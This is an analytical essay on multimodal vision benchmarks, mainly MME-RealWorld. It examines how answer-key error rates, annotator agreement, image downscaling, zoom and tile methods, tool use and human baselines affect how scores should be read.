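Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the low scores on MME-RealWorld in 2024. If 12.9% of its keys were wrong and Qwen2-VL never matched a wrong key, the model's score of 56.5% would correspond to a true accuracy of 0.565 / 0.871, or about 65%. At that level, perception still accounts for much of the failure. But the same error rate would make it impossible to tell whether a model that scores 85% has much room to improve.

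SAFIRE offers a rough check on m. Li and colleagues corrected the 2,800 audited questions and tested eight models on them. The models scored 1.30 to 5.36 points higher than on the full benchmark. The audited questions may be easier or harder than the rest, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of the corrections alone. If the corrections explained the whole gain, and the models were as accurate on the corrected questions as on the others, the formula would put m between about 22% and 51%. Random guessing among four options would match a wrong key about 25% of the time, so at least some of the models may have repeated the key's mistakes more often than chance would explain.

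Wrong keys can also change a ranking. If two models match wrong keys equally often, an error rate of 12.9% shrinks the gap between them by 12.9% but doesn't change their order. If one matches half of the wrong keys and the other a fifth, the first gains 0.129 × 0.3, or 3.9 points, on the second. SAFIRE's ranking was mostly the same on the corrected questions, although InternVL3.5-8B rose from seventh to fifth of the eight models. Models from the Qwen family, which includes the model that wrote the questions, did relatively well on the benchmark. Li and colleagues consider this family advantage small compared with the gap between models and people.

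### Double annotation and agreement

In double annotation, two people answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree, the case goes to adjudication, in which a third person decides or the two discuss it until they agree. In ordinary review, by contrast, the reviewer starts from an existing answer and may accept it too readily. Volkov and colleagues list a similar risk as a limitation of their own work, because model suggestions may have influenced their annotators.

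In theory, double annotation removes most errors. Suppose two annotators each get 10% of the items wrong, independently, and pick one of four wrong options at random. They will give the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × ¼, or 0.25%, of the items. All their other mistakes produce disagreements, which adjudication can resolve.

Real mistakes are less independent. Two tired annotators may well misread the same letter on a sign, or share a habit such as leaving half-hidden cars out of a count. Volkov and colleagues point out that a majority vote reduces random errors but doesn't remove shared biases. They cite earlier research in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels for categories that are hard to tell apart.

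The share of items on which annotators agree can also be misleading. Suppose that two people each mark 100 answers as right or wrong. Both accept 90, both reject 4, and each rejects 3 that the other accepts. They agree on 94 of the 100. But each accepts 93%, and two people who accepted answers at that rate at random would already agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%, of them. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

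κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gwet's AC1, which the multilingual project used, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.93 for the same 100 answers. An agreement score is hard to interpret unless readers know which statistic it is and what share of answers the annotators accepted.

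In MMTA's human check, two annotators independently checked 100 braking labels and 100 place descriptions, and adjudication resolved their disagreements. Kappa was 0.91 for the labels and 0.69 for the descriptions. The lower kappa may still reflect few disagreements. If the annotators were marking each description right or wrong, and each rejected about 7%, they would have disagreed on only about 4 of the 100.

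### The unknown error rate of MME-RealWorld

Zhang and colleagues write that several annotators had to answer and double-check many of the hard questions in MME-RealWorld. However, their account of quality control includes no agreement statistic or estimate of how many wrong keys remain. No outside audit of the answer keys appears to have been published for MME-RealWorld or for two other high-resolution benchmarks, V\*Bench and HR-Bench. The closest evidence is Degtiarev and colleagues' check of MMStar, in which fine-grained perception questions had the most suspect keys.

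Small objects are especially hard to label reliably. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every object in an image, but gave this up because some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and annotators could recognize them only from context after enlarging the image. The labels depended on how hard each person looked. In a high-resolution benchmark, counting everything in a scene also depends heavily on effort, more than answering a question about one sign, where the annotator at least knows what to look for. The English version of MME-RealWorld has more than 3,500 counting questions.

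The multiple-choice format provides some protection against miscounts by annotators. In one published example, the options for the number of cars are 84, 77, 11 and 59, so an annotator who missed two cars would probably still have picked the right option if the options had already been written. In another, about aircraft in a satellite image, the options are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, so missing a single plane could change the answer.

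An audit could check a random sample from each domain rather than all 29,429 items. People could answer the sampled questions without seeing the key, and experts could then settle every disagreement using the full image and any source labels. The samples should be larger for counting and driving questions, because counts depend on how much effort goes into them and driving answers may depend on facts that the image doesn't show.

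## Image resolution, object size and zooming

An item can have a correct answer key and an enormous image and still be easy to see. Much depends on how many pixels the object in question covers once the image has reached the model. If a service shrinks the long side of an image from L to L′ pixels, an object p pixels wide ends up

p′ = p × L′ / L

pixels wide. The largest image in MME-RealWorld measures 5304 by 7952 pixels. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mini-Gemini-HD, one of the models they tested in 2024, resized large images to 672 by 672. With the long side at 672, an object 40 pixels wide shrinks to

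40 × 672 / 7952 ≈ 3.4 pixels.

In an average MME-RealWorld image, whose long side is about 2000 pixels, the same object would keep about 13 pixels.

Shrinking an image doesn't change the share of it that an object fills, so a higher-resolution image makes a question harder only if the target fills a smaller share. The extra pixels are useless to a model that receives only the shrunken copy, but they help a model that can crop the original.

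The limits that Vohra and Xu list for current services leave a 40-pixel object with very different sizes:

| Model and setting | Limit | Width left in a 2000 × 1500 image | Width left in a 5304 × 7952 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Claude models | 1,568 tokens | 25 | 7 |
| Newer Claude models | 4,784 tokens | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" setting | 2,500 patches | 36 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default setting | rejects images above 30,000 patches | 40 | image rejected |
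| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,384 tokens | 40 | 25 |

OpenAI's default setting would reject the largest MME-RealWorld image because it needs 41,334 patches (166 × 249). Gemini is missing from the table because Google publishes a token limit but not the number of pixels each token covers.

### Benchmarks with larger images

V\*Bench has 191 questions about everyday scenes. Some are about an attribute of a small object, and others are about the position of one object relative to another, such as whether a soccer ball is to the left or right of a water dispenser. HR-Bench has 4K and 8K versions, each with questions about single objects and questions about several. *BVS* (Li and Peng, 2026) gives the average image sizes of all three test sets.

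*XLRS-Bench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the largest images. It contains 1,400 aerial and satellite pictures, 827 of which measure 10,000 by 10,000 pixels. (The paper gives 840, apparently counting 13 that measure 11,500 by 7,500.) The benchmark's 16 subtasks include counting objects, naming their colors, planning a route between two places and counting what changed between two pictures of the same area. Models also have to draw boxes around objects and write long descriptions.

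| Benchmark | Average image (pixels) | Megapixels |
|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld | 2000 × 1500 | 3.0 |
| V\*Bench | 2246 × 1583 | 3.6 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 4024 × 3503 | 14.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 7431 × 5358 | 39.8 |
| XLRS-Bench | 8500 × 8500 | 72.3 |

(Except for MME-RealWorld, the megapixels are average width times average height, which only approximates the average area.)

Zhang and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, MME-RealWorld has the highest average resolution of any benchmark of its kind. This is wrong, because their comparison leaves out two benchmarks with larger images. One is V\*Bench, whose average image has about 18% more pixels. The other is HR-Bench, which a survey from August 2024 already listed. The average image in HR-Bench 8K is about 13 times as large as the average in MME-RealWorld, and nearly as large as MME-RealWorld's largest image.

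MME-RealWorld's average resolution may also come largely from its remote sensing images. The paper's introduction mentions maps that average more than 5000 by 5000 pixels. If that figure covers all 1,298 remote sensing images, they contain at least 32 billion of the benchmark's 40 billion pixels. The other 12,000 or so images would then average at most 0.64 megapixels, less than those in the older MME benchmark. The figure may cover only some of the maps, in which case the imbalance is smaller.

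XLRS-Bench has since overtaken MME-RealWorld in the number of questions as well, with 32,389 multiple-choice questions written by people.

Some objects in XLRS-Bench are only 5 to 10 pixels wide. If a model shrinks an image from 10,000 pixels wide to 2,000, these objects become 1 or 2 pixels wide, and a ship's color can't be recovered from a single pixel that also contains water. In early 2025, the best model averaged about 40% on the English questions. When models had to draw a box around an object, every model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Resolution explains only part of this failure, since GPT-4V succeeded only 5.1% of the time on another remote sensing benchmark with images of just 512 by 512 pixels.

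### Experiments on object size

Vohra and Xu measured how small a detail can be before a model misses it, in a test they call an eye exam. Each image shows a random five-character code, printed in black on a small white label against plain gray. A thick red ring surrounds the label so that the model doesn't have to search for it. The letters come in ten heights from 4 to 128 pixels, on four canvases from 1024 by 768 to 8000 by 6000 pixels. Each combination of height and canvas has 20 codes, so every setting is tested on 800 images. The readable size is the letter height at which the model gets the whole code right half the time.

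| Model and setting | 1024-pixel canvas | 2048 | 4096 | 8000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, newer limit | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, older limit | 4.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, newer limit | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high setting | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
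| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

All the models could read tiny letters on the smallest canvas, but on the largest canvas most models needed letters about three times as tall, and even taller ones at the lower settings.

Comparing Claude's two limits gives a fairly clean test of whether shrinking is the cause. On the two largest canvases, the newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one. If shrinking were the only cause, the readable size under the older limit should also be 1.74 times as large. The ratio was very close to this on the 8000-pixel canvas, at 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. The explanation fits less well on the 4096-pixel canvas, where the ratio was only about 1.55 for both models.

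Token counts were a poor guide to the detail Gemini receives. Flash could read letters as small as 0.15 of a token high on the smallest canvas and 0.06 of a token high on the largest, so its tokens must carry more detail when the image is large. It behaves as if the high setting shrinks images to about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels on the long side. Comparing models by token count would therefore understate the detail Gemini receives.

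Qwen's result is harder to explain, because the service that hosts it passes on the three smaller canvases at full size, yet the readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. The long sequence of tokens may be the cause. Schild and de Melo found little such effect in models that accept images at their native size, but reading five characters exactly may be a more sensitive test than the benchmark questions they used.

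A target can be well above the readable size and still be hard to see in a real scene. The marked targets in V\*Bench have a median shorter side of 36 pixels, and newer Claude models receive the average image at full size. Cutting the photos into tiles still raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 8 to 18 points. Vohra and Xu had hoped an agent could use the eye exam to decide in advance which photos to enlarge. Under their rule, the agent would not enlarge a photo if a detail 16 pixels high would remain readable. Almost every photo met this condition for Claude and Gemini, and accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than with tiles. Printed text that a model reads half the time is evidently much easier to see than a half-hidden object against a busy background.

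Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?*, took a different approach. They generated 18,204 questions automatically from the labels in five datasets of driving, aerial and underwater images. Every target covers at most 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32 by 32 square. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.2, scored 58.97%, and people scored 82.5%. (The human results for individual tasks fit samples of only about 20 to 25 questions each, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

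This study shows that models often fail on small objects, but it doesn't establish the size at which they start to fail, because its main experiments don't compare the same target at different sizes. Its size limit for objects is also set in pixels rather than as a share of the image. A 32-by-32-pixel object is easy to overlook in the largest image (4731 by 2789 pixels) but covers 1.7% of the smallest (260 by 233). Han and colleagues also shrank the underwater photos to make their objects small enough to meet the limit, so those targets have few pixels even before a service resizes the images.

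Some of the low scores may have little to do with how well a model perceives images. In one driving task, models must identify the position of small objects inside a red rectangle. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 87.1%, while the newer and larger Qwen3-VL-8B scored 24.9%, about chance level. The newer model's perception is unlikely to be that much worse. The two models probably express positions in different coordinate systems, and the questions suit the older model's.

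Making a model larger improved accuracy only a little. In the InternVL3.5 family, increasing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from 1 billion to 14 billion raised accuracy by about 4 points on driving and underwater images and 7 points on aerial ones. The 4-billion version did worse on driving images than the 1-billion version.

### Items that survive shrinking

Some questions about large images remain easy at lower resolution. To count them, a researcher could test a model on every item at full size and at several smaller sizes, and see which answers change. If the model still reliably answers an item correctly at 672 pixels, the item doesn't test high-resolution perception.

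The photo experiment by Vohra and Xu comes close to such a test. They used 601 multiple-choice questions: all 191 from V\*Bench, 150 from HR-Bench 8K, and 260 about remote sensing and monitoring from the Lite version of MME-RealWorld. They sent each photo whole, and then as an overview with four or nine tiles cut from the original. Newer Claude models receive 304 of the photos at full size and shrink the other 297.

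| Model | Gain from tiles, full-size photos | Gain from tiles, shrunken photos |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.2 points | 16.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.3 points | 17.2 points |

Tiles helped Sonnet about three times as much when the service had shrunk the photo as when it hadn't, which suggests that lost pixels caused many of its errors. The difference is much smaller for Haiku, which seems to benefit from enlargement even when it already has all the pixels, perhaps because a small object then fills more of each picture. The comparison is imperfect because the shrunk and full-size photos have different questions, and the larger photos may also have smaller or better-hidden targets.

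A benchmark's images can quickly stop being "high-resolution" in practice. For Claude models with the newer limit, about half of these questions require no shrinking of the image.

Results from XLRS-Bench suggest that shrinking an image harms performance on some kinds of question more than others. Eight models scored between 68% and 75% in English on spotting and interpreting anomalies, such as exposed land that might cause a landslide, but only 28% to 40% on counting. XLRS-Bench explains that anomaly questions need little local detail, so a compressed image is often enough. The wording of the options may also help models answer them. An average over both kinds of question is therefore a poor measure of how well models perceive fine detail.

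In MME-RealWorld, Zhang and colleagues compare two multimodal models with similar language models and training data. Mini-Gemini-7B-HD, which accepts larger images, scored 31.1% on the perception questions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 26.5%. The paper calls Mini-Gemini-7B-HD "far superior", which fits the monitoring images (34.2% against 19.1%) but not the driving images, where it did slightly worse. InternVL-2 accepts larger images than Qwen2-VL but scored about 3 points lower on perception; accepting larger images helps only if the model can find the relevant details in them.

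### How a model searches an image

Several methods let models zoom in on part of an image, as people do when they can't make something out. The methods differ mainly in how they select that part. Li and Peng's method, Bayesian Visual Search, needs no extra training.

The method first makes a rough heat map of the places in the image that might matter. The model processes the question and the whole image once, and the method traces which image tokens most influenced the last input token. It follows the attention weights backward from the network's final layer and stops halfway, because the weights become too diffuse further back. In tests on V\*Bench, these maps covered 92.9% of the regions needed to answer the questions, while maps traced through all the layers covered only 12.0%.

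The method then looks at one crop at a time. For every position and zoom level, it keeps an estimate μ of how relevant that view is and a measure σ of how uncertain the estimate is. It picks the view with the highest value of

μ + √β × σ,

where β controls how strongly it favors unexplored places. Suppose that √β is 2. A view with an estimated relevance of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05 gets 0.7, and one with 0.4 and 0.2 gets 0.8. The method looks at the second view, even though its estimate is lower, because the method knows less about it. The model receives this crop and rates its relevance to the question from 0 to 1.

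The method also uses this rating to update its estimates for similar views. It applies a tight crop's rating to a smaller area than a wide view's, because a small shift can push the target out of a tight crop entirely but hardly changes a wide view. It stops after rating at most five views.

Finally, the method keeps only the rows and columns of pixels that pass through a relevant region, and the model answers from this smaller picture. Removing the other pixels brings a soccer ball and a distant water dispenser close together. Their left-to-right order stays the same, which is enough for many position questions, but the distance between them shrinks.

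With this search, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 82.7% to 93.2% on V\*Bench, from 77.9% to 84.8% on HR-Bench 4K and from 72.8% to 79.5% on HR-Bench 8K. Most of the gain on HR-Bench 8K came from questions about a single object, where the score rose from 85.5% to 95.8%. On questions about several objects, which also require the model to compare what it finds, the score rose only from 60.1% to 63.3%.

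The advantage of Bayesian Visual Search over other search methods is less certain. ZoomEye, which explores an image as a tree of progressively smaller views, reached 90.1% on V\*Bench with the same model, 3.1 points lower, a difference of six questions. Bayesian Visual Search does need far fewer runs of the model. On HR-Bench 8K it passed 78% with fewer than five runs, while ZoomEye and another method needed 20 to 35 for similar or lower scores.

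On MMStar, whose images are small, the search barely changed the overall score (66.2% before and 66.1% after). Scores rose by 4 points on fine-grained perception but fell by 3.6 on science and technology and by 2 on logical reasoning. Cropping can remove context that a question needs.

### Tiles with and without a vote

A much simpler method failed on MME-RealWorld. Zhang and colleagues cut each image into nine equal tiles and asked the full question about each tile separately. If all nine answers were E, the abstention option, the final answer was E. Otherwise, it was the most common answer other than E.

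| Model | Whole image | Nine tiles with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 59.0% | 47.9% |
| InternVL-2 | 55.8% | 43.8% |
| SliME-8B | 40.3% | 38.8% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons. The objects are so small that they remain difficult even within a tile. A cut can split the target. A phrase such as "in the upper right corner" refers to the whole image, so it points to the wrong place in eight of the nine tiles.

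The vote is probably another cause. A small target usually lies in one tile, so the correct answer gets one vote. The model should answer E for the other eight, but if it guesses on three of them and two guesses agree, the wrong answer wins by two votes to one. Voting works even worse for counting questions. If 84 cars are spread over nine tiles, no tile shows all 84, and the method doesn't add up the separate counts. Qwen2-VL's score on diagrams and tables also fell, from 70.2% to 49.3%, presumably because a cut can separate a number from its row or column heading.

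Zhang and colleagues conclude that simple ways of cutting up an image are unlikely to help much, but later results contradict this. Vohra and Xu also used tiles, but they sent them all in a single request with an overview of the photo, and overlapped neighboring tiles by a tenth. The model could then see where each tile belonged and combine what the tiles showed. Accuracy rose by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. These models were also two years newer and may be better at handling many pictures at once, which could explain part of the reversal.

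They also tested a two-step zoom. The model first specifies the region it needs, then receives the overview together with a crop of that region from the original image, including a margin. This used about 40% as many image tokens as tiling.

| Model | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
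| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

Zooming takes time and money, so an agent would ideally do it only when necessary. This requires the model to detect when an image lacks the detail it needs. Vohra and Xu looked at the questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photo. In about half of these cases, both Claude and Gemini chose an added option stating that the image did not show enough detail. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of the cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. Sending tiles only after an unsure reply gave Sonnet a score of 82.9%, almost as high as always sending them. With the same policy, the Gemini models scored 2.7 to 3.7 points lower than when they always received tiles.

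### Scores with tools

Once a model can crop, enlarge or measure an image, its score no longer describes the model alone. It also depends on the tools, the number of steps allowed and the instructions for using them. On V\*Bench these can matter more than the choice of model:

| Model | Whole image | With search or tools | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 68.1% | 91.6% | Bayesian Visual Search |
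| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.7% | 93.2% | Bayesian Visual Search |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.7% | 90.1% | its own image tool |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.6% | 70.8% | 13 tools |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 47.9% | 76.0% | 13 tools |

The two 8-billion-parameter models in Li and Peng's experiments are 14.6 points apart without search and 1.6 points apart with it. The scores with search are little help in judging which model sees better in a single look, but someone who plans to use the models with a search method might reasonably treat them as equals. Those scores also involve another model, because Li and Peng took the heat maps from an older Qwen model to save time.

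The last two rows come from *MuSEAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which gave models tools for cropping, zooming, reading text, estimating depth and searching the web, among other things. It tested them on 96 of the V\*Bench questions and used the rest to collect past experience for its own agent. Tools also helped on half of MME-RealWorld's Lite version, where they raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 28.5% to 41.5%.

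Their results without tools are strangely low. A Qwen3-VL model with 32 billion parameters scored less than half as much as the 8-billion-parameter version did in Li and Peng's tests. On the questions about relative position, where the model typically has to choose between two sides, it got 57.9%, not much better than guessing. The different halves of the benchmark can't explain this. The model may have received smaller images, or the scoring program may have failed to read some replies. The low starting scores make the benefit of tools look larger, and the two papers give very different impressions of Qwen3-VL's visual ability.

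Wang and colleagues' own agent adds a memory of useful decisions from earlier attempts. With this memory, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 85.4% on V\*Bench, compared with 70.8% with tools alone. It scored 78.1% when the memory came only from other benchmarks, so about half of the gain depended on practice with questions from the same benchmark. Such practice is useful for someone with many similar images, but the gain from it is not evidence of better perception in general.

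More inspection does not always produce better answers. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models 161 tasks about scientific images, along with tools for running code and inspecting pictures. Each model tries every task three times and gets credit for it only if all three answers are correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

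The models used their tools differently on a task that asks for the molecular weight of a protein, which appears as a faint spot in a gel (a slab in which proteins separate by size). GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image four times, looked at it and answered correctly in six turns. Sonnet also answered correctly, but took 18 turns, in which it measured the scale, drew guide lines and calculated the weight. Grok 4.7 used 27 turns and looked at 20 images, but chose the wrong range. It seems to have measured the position of the printed label and its arrow instead of the spot, so its further measurements started from the wrong place and could not correct the mistake.

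The original image in this task is only 412 by 409 pixels, so no service needs to shrink it. Enlarging it adds no information but spreads the original pixels over more tokens, which may make them easier for a model to use. Artificial Analysis ran all the models with tools, so these results can't show how much the tools helped.

Input limits can distort a score even more than tools do. OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of the 601 photos that Vohra and Xu sent, including 144 of the 150 from HR-Bench. They counted each rejection as a wrong answer, so GPT-6.1 Sol got only 50.7% with whole photos. It got 79.0% on the 386 photos that the service accepted. A leaderboard that showed only the 50.7% would make Sol look far worse than Sonnet at seeing small objects, although the main difference was OpenAI's upload rule.

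The original results for MME-RealWorld have a similar problem. Some of its remote sensing images are as large as 139 MB, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted at most 5 MB per image, and GPT-4o and Gemini at most 20 MB, so Zhang and colleagues compressed the images to fit. Gemini 1.5 Pro then scored 14.0% on remote sensing and GPT-4o-mini 6.7%, both below the 20% expected from guessing. Poor perception alone would not push a score below chance. The closed models also chose the abstention option too often and sometimes refused to answer, and the published scores don't separate these causes from the effect of compression.

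A score on large images is hard to interpret unless readers know the size of the images the model received, how many images the service rejected or compressed, and how those cases were scored. For a system with tools, readers also need to know which tools it had, how many steps it could take and whether it was trained on the same benchmark. Running the same model on the same items without tools would show how much of the score comes from the initial image alone.

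## How difficulty is selected and measured

An item can be hard for reasons other than the small size of an object. A careful person can answer MME-RealWorld's question about the 133 cars and motorcycles, but counting them probably takes minutes. Another question asks whether a van is blue, red, silver or black, which takes almost no effort to answer once the person has found the van. A model's failure on the counting question therefore means something different from its failure on the van question.

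### Laborious items and easy ones

People also make mistakes in long counts, so a model that gets 70% of counting questions right might be about as accurate as a person counting quickly. A low score on these questions matters mainly because the work is worth automating, as Zhang and colleagues argue for counting airplanes in satellite images. A low score on questions like the one about the van is stronger evidence of a perception problem, because nearly everyone would agree on the answer and nobody would get it wrong from fatigue.

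The items that tire people are not always the ones that models miss. These are the scores of the two strongest models of 2024 on some of MME-RealWorld's subtasks:

| Question | InternVL-2 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Counting vehicles, monitoring | 70.1% | 55.6% |
| Counting people, monitoring | 59.7% | 35.7% |
| Color or orientation of a vehicle, monitoring | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| Location of a vehicle, monitoring | 25.7% | 19.9% |
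| Counting objects, remote sensing | 25.7% | 21.2% |
| Color of an object, remote sensing | 47.4% | 50.9% |

In the monitoring images, both models were much better at counting vehicles than at describing one, partly because a rough estimate can be enough to pick the right count. For the scene with 133 vehicles, the options are 26, 80, 92 and 133. Some counting questions also ask about objects that aren't there, and the 2024 models chose the abstention option so often that they got many of these right. GPT-4o chose it on 94% of the monitoring items where that was the right answer. In satellite images, where the options can be as close as 1, 2 and 3, both models counted little better than chance.

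*StateSight* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, sorted items by how hard people find them by giving the same 60 items to 30 adults. They had no time limit and could zoom in, but could not use calculators, AI systems, internet searches or scratch drawings. An item counts as easy if at least 80% of them (24 people) got it right, and as hard if fewer than 70% (at most 20 people) did. These thresholds are so close that some items would probably change groups if another 30 people took the test. The sorting is still useful because a model's failure on an item that nearly everyone solves is much easier to interpret than a low average score.

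### A weak model's score

The simplest way to measure a benchmark's difficulty is to run a weak model on it. Zhang and colleagues use LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023. It scored 24.9% on MME-RealWorld, its lowest score among the benchmarks they compared, and they present this as evidence that their tasks are the most challenging.

The figure seems to come from the Chinese version. Weighting LLaVA's perception and reasoning scores by the number of items gives 24.9% in Chinese but 26.3% in English. This small difference matters because both scores are close to what a model would get by guessing.

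Raw scores are also a poor way to compare benchmarks with different numbers of options. A simple correction is

(s − g) / (1 − g),

where s is the score and g is the score expected from guessing. It gives 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. With five options, LLaVA's corrected score on MME-RealWorld is (0.249 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 6%. On MMStar, which has four options, its raw score of 30.3% becomes about 7%. The two benchmarks are therefore about equally hard for this model, although MMStar's images average only 0.19 megapixels. A weak model's score can show that a test is hard for that model, but not that high resolution is the reason.

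Even 20% is too low an estimate for guessing on MME-RealWorld. Because the abstention option is correct in at most 5% of items, a program that picked at random among the other four would get at least

0.95 / 4 = 23.75%.

LLaVA barely beat that. It got exactly the same scores as another small model, ShareGPT4V-7B, on reading diagrams (18.30%) and tables (20.71%). Two models that were really reading the images would be unlikely to match to the second decimal. Both may have been choosing the first option when unsure, which Zhang and colleagues found smaller models often do.

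A score near the guessing rate also doesn't measure how far the questions are beyond the model's ability. A slightly better model might be able to answer half of them, or none.

### Frontier models' scores

Stronger models give a more informative measure of difficulty because their scores vary more. On MME-RealWorld's English perception questions, the 29 models tested in 2024 scored from 18% to 59%. But this measure depends on the date and on which models the researchers chose, so the same questions seem easier each time a better model appears.

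Measured difficulty also depends on the mix of questions. For the Lite version of MME-RealWorld, Zhang and colleagues sampled about 50 questions per subtask from the full benchmark, which reduced the share of relatively easy text-reading questions. Qwen2-VL's score fell from 56.4% to 46.7%, which they take as a sign that Lite is harder, but GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 45.2% to 46.4%. Qwen2-VL's lead therefore shrank from 11.2 points to 0.3.

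A strong model can score low because the items are hard, but also because the answer keys are wrong or the wording is unclear. A human baseline, the accuracy of people on the same items under stated conditions, helps separate these causes. If people agree with the key on 95% of the items, most of the model's failures are probably real errors.

### Human baselines

Zhang and colleagues describe their questions as "extremely challenging even for humans". As evidence, they say that many questions needed several annotators to answer and double-check them, but they report scores only for models.

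This claim is also hard to reconcile with others in the paper. The rules for annotators require that people can always find the answer in the image, except where abstention is correct. The paper also says that predicting what a vehicle or person will do next is not difficult for people in unambiguous situations. People may well find every answer if they look long enough, but near-perfect human accuracy isn't a safe assumption, since people scored only 82.5% on Han and colleagues' questions about small objects. Without measuring human accuracy, nobody can tell whether the best score in 2024 was 5 points below people or 40, so the paper's remarks about the gap to human-level reasoning are plausible guesses.

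*DiCoBench* (Li and Peng, 2026) measured human accuracy on fine detail. In each of its 765 items, the task is to find a small difference between two large images or something they have in common. The question doesn't name the object, so it gives no hint about where to look. The images come from V\*Bench. An image-editing model altered areas smaller than 5% of the picture, and people checked the results. Human participants averaged 98.3%, and the best model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 58.1%.

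The participants were eight PhD students who had not seen the test before. Two had 30 seconds, two had 60, two had 120 and two had no limit. Accuracy rose with time, and the gap between people and the best models was narrower at the shorter limits, so the 98.3% presumably comes from the two students with unlimited time. It is good evidence that patient people can find the answers, but weak evidence of what most people would see at a glance. The models had to reply with a single letter and no written reasoning.

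Li and Peng also tested why the items are hard. For a tenth of them, they marked the relevant spot by hand and gave Qwen3-VL-8B only that part of the image. Accuracy rose clearly, and rose further when they enlarged the crops to the original image size. So much of the difficulty for that model comes from finding and making out the detail, which is what a perception benchmark should test.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tests whether models can infer things that an image implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. It has 522 tasks, 234 of them based on videos. Twenty annotators answered in their own words, as the models did, and got 93.1% right. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 55.4% on the leaderboard that Scale Labs maintains.

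There seem to be few human answers. Annotators were unsure about 63 tasks and got 85.7% of those right, compared with 94.1% of the other 459. That makes 486 correct answers out of 522, which fits one answer per task, or about 26 tasks per person. One answer per task is enough for a reasonable average, but it can't show which individual tasks people find hard.

The high human score, 93.1%, is also partly a result of how Guo and colleagues selected the tasks. Three reviewers in turn had to approve each task, and they dropped any on which people's answers differed, leaving only 522 of 3,466. This selection makes sense for a test of what people find obvious, but the score doesn't measure how well people would do on all the questions the annotators first wrote.

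| Benchmark | People tested | Conditions for people | Human score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCoBench | 8 PhD students | multiple choice, four time limits | 98.3% | 58.1% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 20 annotators | free-form answers | 93.1% | 55.4% |
| MME-RealWorld | none reported | none reported | none reported | 56.5% (2024) |

The best-model scores are similar, but only the first two have a human score to compare them with. The gap of nearly 40 points between the human and best-model scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense shouldn't count as evidence about high-resolution perception, because that benchmark's reviewers rejected any task whose answer became obvious from a sharp crop of the right spot. MME-RealWorld set out to collect exactly those tasks.

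### Selection by model failure

Benchmark builders can also make a test hard by keeping only questions that current models get wrong. *WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026) selected its 2,000 four-option questions this way.

The researchers first listed 2,000 visual concepts in seven domains, such as living things, documents and web pages. A language model proposed most of the categories, and people removed or merged the redundant ones. The researchers then looked for one image per concept, mostly with search engines, and preferred busy scenes to close-ups of a single object. An annotator wrote a question about each image, tested it on several leading models, and revised it until at least one model answered wrongly.

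When annotators test each question on models before keeping it, they find out immediately whether it is too easy, so they don't spend time on items that every model answers correctly. They also discover failures they might not have predicted. For example, one WorldBench question asks about the shape of a throw pillow with three colors, which doesn't sound difficult for a leading model. Zhang and colleagues also wanted questions that are hard for models, but they don't describe testing each one on models before keeping it.

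The disadvantage is that the resulting scores are too low for the models used as filters. Suppose that four models each answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. All four are right on 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the questions, so the filter keeps the other 59%. On those questions, each of the four has an accuracy of

(0.80 − 0.41) / 0.59 ≈ 66%.

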